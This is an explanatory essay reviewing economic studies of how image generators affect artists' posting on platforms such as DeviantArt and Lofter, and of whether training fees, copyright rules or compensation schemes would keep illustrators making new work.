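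Other image generators had opened to the public in the preceding months, so artists may have been reacting partly to new competition, as the illustrators on Pixiv may have been. Lin checked this by tracking 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists did not cut back on Instagram, which suggests that they were still making pictures but keeping them off DeviantArt. Instagram pictures that were also posted on DeviantArt generally got more likes and comments on Instagram than those that were not. That gap did not change significantly after DreamUp arrived, so the artists do not seem to have begun withholding their best work in particular.

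Artists who withhold their work can lose commissions and jobs. DeviantArt's users commission pictures there, and games and animation companies search the site for people to hire. An artist who hides her portfolio from a generator also hides it from clients, so the people with the most to lose from displacement may be the least able to withhold their work. About 11% of the artists in Lin's sample took up AI, and the established artists among them published 55% to 60% more, which keeps the site active even if others leave.

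Creators' reactions on two Chinese websites show more clearly what they object to. According to *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, activity fell on Lofter after it launched an image generator and rose on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned generated art. Popular creators and those active on several sites cut back most on Lofter. Lin cites an earlier estimate that artists on Lofter published 40% to 50% fewer works, and that the fall continued after Lofter removed the generator. In their posts, creators complained about being replaced, poor quality and copyright infringement. Paying for training data would, at best, address only the copyright complaint.

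These studies measure uploads, not commissions. They suggest that a threat to leave is credible when a site needs a steady supply of new work. They give much less reason to think that an individual illustrator can use that threat against a company that has already trained its model.

### Whether payment leads to new work

The best economic argument that payment could keep creators working is that developers may still need new human work in future. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, build a two-period model. In the first period, the most skilled people choose to make their own work, those in the middle generate it with AI, and the least skilled make nothing. In the second, an AI company can improve its generator by training on good human work from the first period and any older work it has not yet used.

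A training fee raises the return on human work:

expected profit = (β + f × chance of purchase) × skill − cost

Skill is the probability that the work turns out well, β is what its maker earns from ordinary buyers if it does, and f is the training fee. The chance of purchase is the amount of data the company wants divided by the total amount of old and new data available.

In their illustrations, Yang and Zhang set β at 0.6 and the cost at 0.3. Leaving aside the option of generating the work, a person then needs a skill of at least 0.5 to break even. If the company is certain to buy every good new work for a fee of 0.2, the minimum falls to 0.375, and more people find it worth making something. But if the company has plenty of older work to choose from and buys only one new work in ten, the minimum is 0.484, barely below the 0.5 needed without a fee. An illustrator considering a new drawing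 today is closer to the second case if the generator can still learn from decades of existing pictures.

The best fee depends on how much unused data is left. When it is abundant, Yang and Zhang find that free training produces the best generator and the highest total benefit, because a fee raises the AI company's costs without prompting new work that it needs. When data is scarce, free training can leave too little new human work to learn from, and a moderate fee improves the generator. If the fee is very high, the company stops buying data, so creators receive no training income and make the same choices as if training were free.

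They also find that when data is abundant, free training maximises creators' income in the second period. But the model counts everyone who sells a work as a creator, including people who generate it, so creators' combined income can rise while illustrators lose commissions. Even when data is scarce, the fee leads people to make more human work than ordinary buyers want, so it might keep an illustrator drawing, but for the AI company.

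The case for a fee also depends on how strongly copyright protects generated work. When protection is strong, more people generate work instead of making their own, and a fee helps restore the supply of new data. Free training does better in the model when protection is weak, as it is in the United States. Copyright also seems to affect what buyers will pay. Yang and Zhang cite research finding that prices for AI-generated art projects on freelance platforms fell by about 32% after a US court ruled that such art could not be copyrighted.

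In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) models how much effort creators put into each work when a developer cannot realistically negotiate with all of them. The harm comes from "leakage", where some people get a copy of the work from the generator instead of buying it. He compares full copyright, no copyright in training, and a rule under which developers train freely but later compensate any creator whose losses exceed a threshold.

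Suppose leakage costs half of all creators 10% of their sales revenue and the other half 30%, and nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. The developer has to compensate only the second group. With the simple cost functions Gans uses, creators choose these levels of quality:

| Rule | Quality of new work |
|---|---|
| Full copyright | 0.25 |
| Compensation after the event | 0.2375 |
| No copyright in training | 0.20 |

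In this example, compensation restores three-quarters of the lost quality. Creators do best under full copyright, even though they receive no training payments. Nobody can negotiate a licence, so the developer doesn't use their work and the generator can't leak it. The lack of competition encourages creators to invest.

Gans nevertheless finds that free training often produces a larger total benefit than full copyright. With average leakage of 20%, as here, this holds even if the creators' work cuts the developer's costs by only half a percent. The threshold is this low partly because he counts leaked copies as a benefit to the people who get them. Compensation after the event can do better than either rule if the developer can afford it. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans found that copyright protection was better than none for small models, where the parties can negotiate.

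Under Gans's rule, a developer would owe an illustrator nothing for a commission lost to a generated cover that copies none of her pictures, because that would not count as leakage. The rule would give her more reason to make pictures that she can license again, but it would not improve her chances of being hired to make the next one.

Unpaid training does not always discourage human work. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* models people who contribute to a shared resource because they want it to exist. In the model, once AI can supply similar contributions, people have more reason to make contributions that take more effort. This may describe volunteers who answer questions on a forum, but it is less relevant to a composer who writes documentary music to pay the rent.

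Payment is more likely to support new work if creators have to make new work to receive it. Chaimanowong models a website where AI-generated works flood some niches and leave others short, and where the owner cannot tell which works are generated. A work earns more where demand is high relative to supply. In one example, a work earns twice as much in a niche where demand is four times supply as in one where they are equal. If the website also shares some of its revenue with selected creators, more creators make high-value work by hand, and the website's profit can rise.

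A similar principle could apply to a book cover. Suppose a fund has £200 to spend on the illustrator in the earlier example. If she receives it as a royalty on her old covers, the publisher still saves £630 by generating the next one. If the fund puts the £200 towards her fee for a new cover, the saving falls to £430. A publisher that thought her cover was worth £500 more than a generated one would therefore hire her only if the money went towards the fee.
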